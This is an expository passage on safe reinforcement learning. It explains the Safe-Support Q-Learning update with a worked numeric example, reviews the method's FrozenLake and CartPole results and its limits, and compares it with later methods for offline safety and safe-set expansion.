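*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) requires that training never visit an unsafe state. Someone has to supply a fixed behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which collects the data and is supposed to stay inside a known safe set. This policy needn't be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to try different actions. The learned policy never acts during training, so its mistakes can't cause harm then.

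This creates a new problem for the critic. If the agent never falls into a hole, nothing in the data marks the hole as bad, and a network may assign a high value to stepping into it. Ordinary Q-learning would pick that value out with its maximum. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with an average weighted towards what the behaviour policy does:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\beta \ln \sum_{a'} \tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s')\, \exp\!\big(Q(s',a')/\beta\big).$$

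Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a little probability spread over all actions, and β (λ in the paper) sets how strongly departures from it are penalised. If $\tilde\pi_b$ were uniform, this term would be the entropy bonus of soft Q-learning, up to a constant. The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. The method has no cost signal, safety critic or limit $d$.

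Suppose a familiar action has a value of 1, and the network wrongly assigns 3 to an untried action. The smoothed behaviour policy takes the untried action with probability 0.01. Ordinary Q-learning would use 3 in its target. At β = 1, the formula gives 1.06, and the final policy takes the untried action 7% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives 2.54, and the final policy takes the untried action almost always. The formula therefore discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them, and how strongly it does so depends on β. Lim and colleagues prove that the update has a unique solution, but this doesn't imply that the resulting policy stays in the safe set.

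They call their central assumption, that the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is safe, "primarily conceptual". They build $\pi_b$ in two ways. In the first, they write rules by hand or train a network to imitate a conventional controller, and add some randomness. In the second, they train a policy to imitate a dataset of safe behaviour. Such a policy can make mistakes and leave the safe set, so here they learn from the recorded data and never let the policy act.

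The tests covered two small tasks. On FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid with holes, Safe-Support Q-learning and ordinary Q-learning both improved on the hand-written behaviour policy, but Safe-Support Q-learning learned faster and more steadily. The other task was to balance a pole on a cart. Lim and colleagues defined angles beyond 9° as unsafe and used a standard feedback controller as the guide. With two possible actions, their method reached the maximum score in all settings, while most rival methods failed or were unstable. When returns were equal, its policies usually tilted the pole less and had fewer unsafe episodes, though some violations remained.

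With continuous actions and a behaviour policy imitated from recorded data, the method did noticeably worse. It stayed cautious and earned little reward, while some rivals did better by extrapolating beyond the data. This limitation comes from the approach itself, which lets the learned policy improve on the behaviour policy only in situations the behaviour policy has already reached. The rivals were all general methods for learning from stored data, without a cost constraint, so the tests don't show how the method compares with a safety critic or with COX-Q. Both tasks also had a known safe way to behave, which is usually not available.

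Several later papers loosen some of these requirements. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) also learns from data with no unsafe examples, but adds a description of the constraint to give the learner some information about what to avoid. *RECREG* (2026) uses a hard restriction where Lim and colleagues use a soft one. Its Q-learning update considers only actions after which a recovery policy could restore safety, and for problems small enough to store in a table, it converges to the best values under that restriction.

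In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the safe set can also grow. The agent starts with a set of states known to be safe and adds a new state only if a nearby one is safe by a wide enough margin. For example, if safety must stay above 0, a visited state has a safety of at least 0.6, and safety can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every state less than 0.3 away is safe. The agent stays within this set, and the paper proves that, with high probability, every state in it is safe. The proof requires a safe starting set, a correct bound on how fast safety can change, and confidence intervals that contain the true values.
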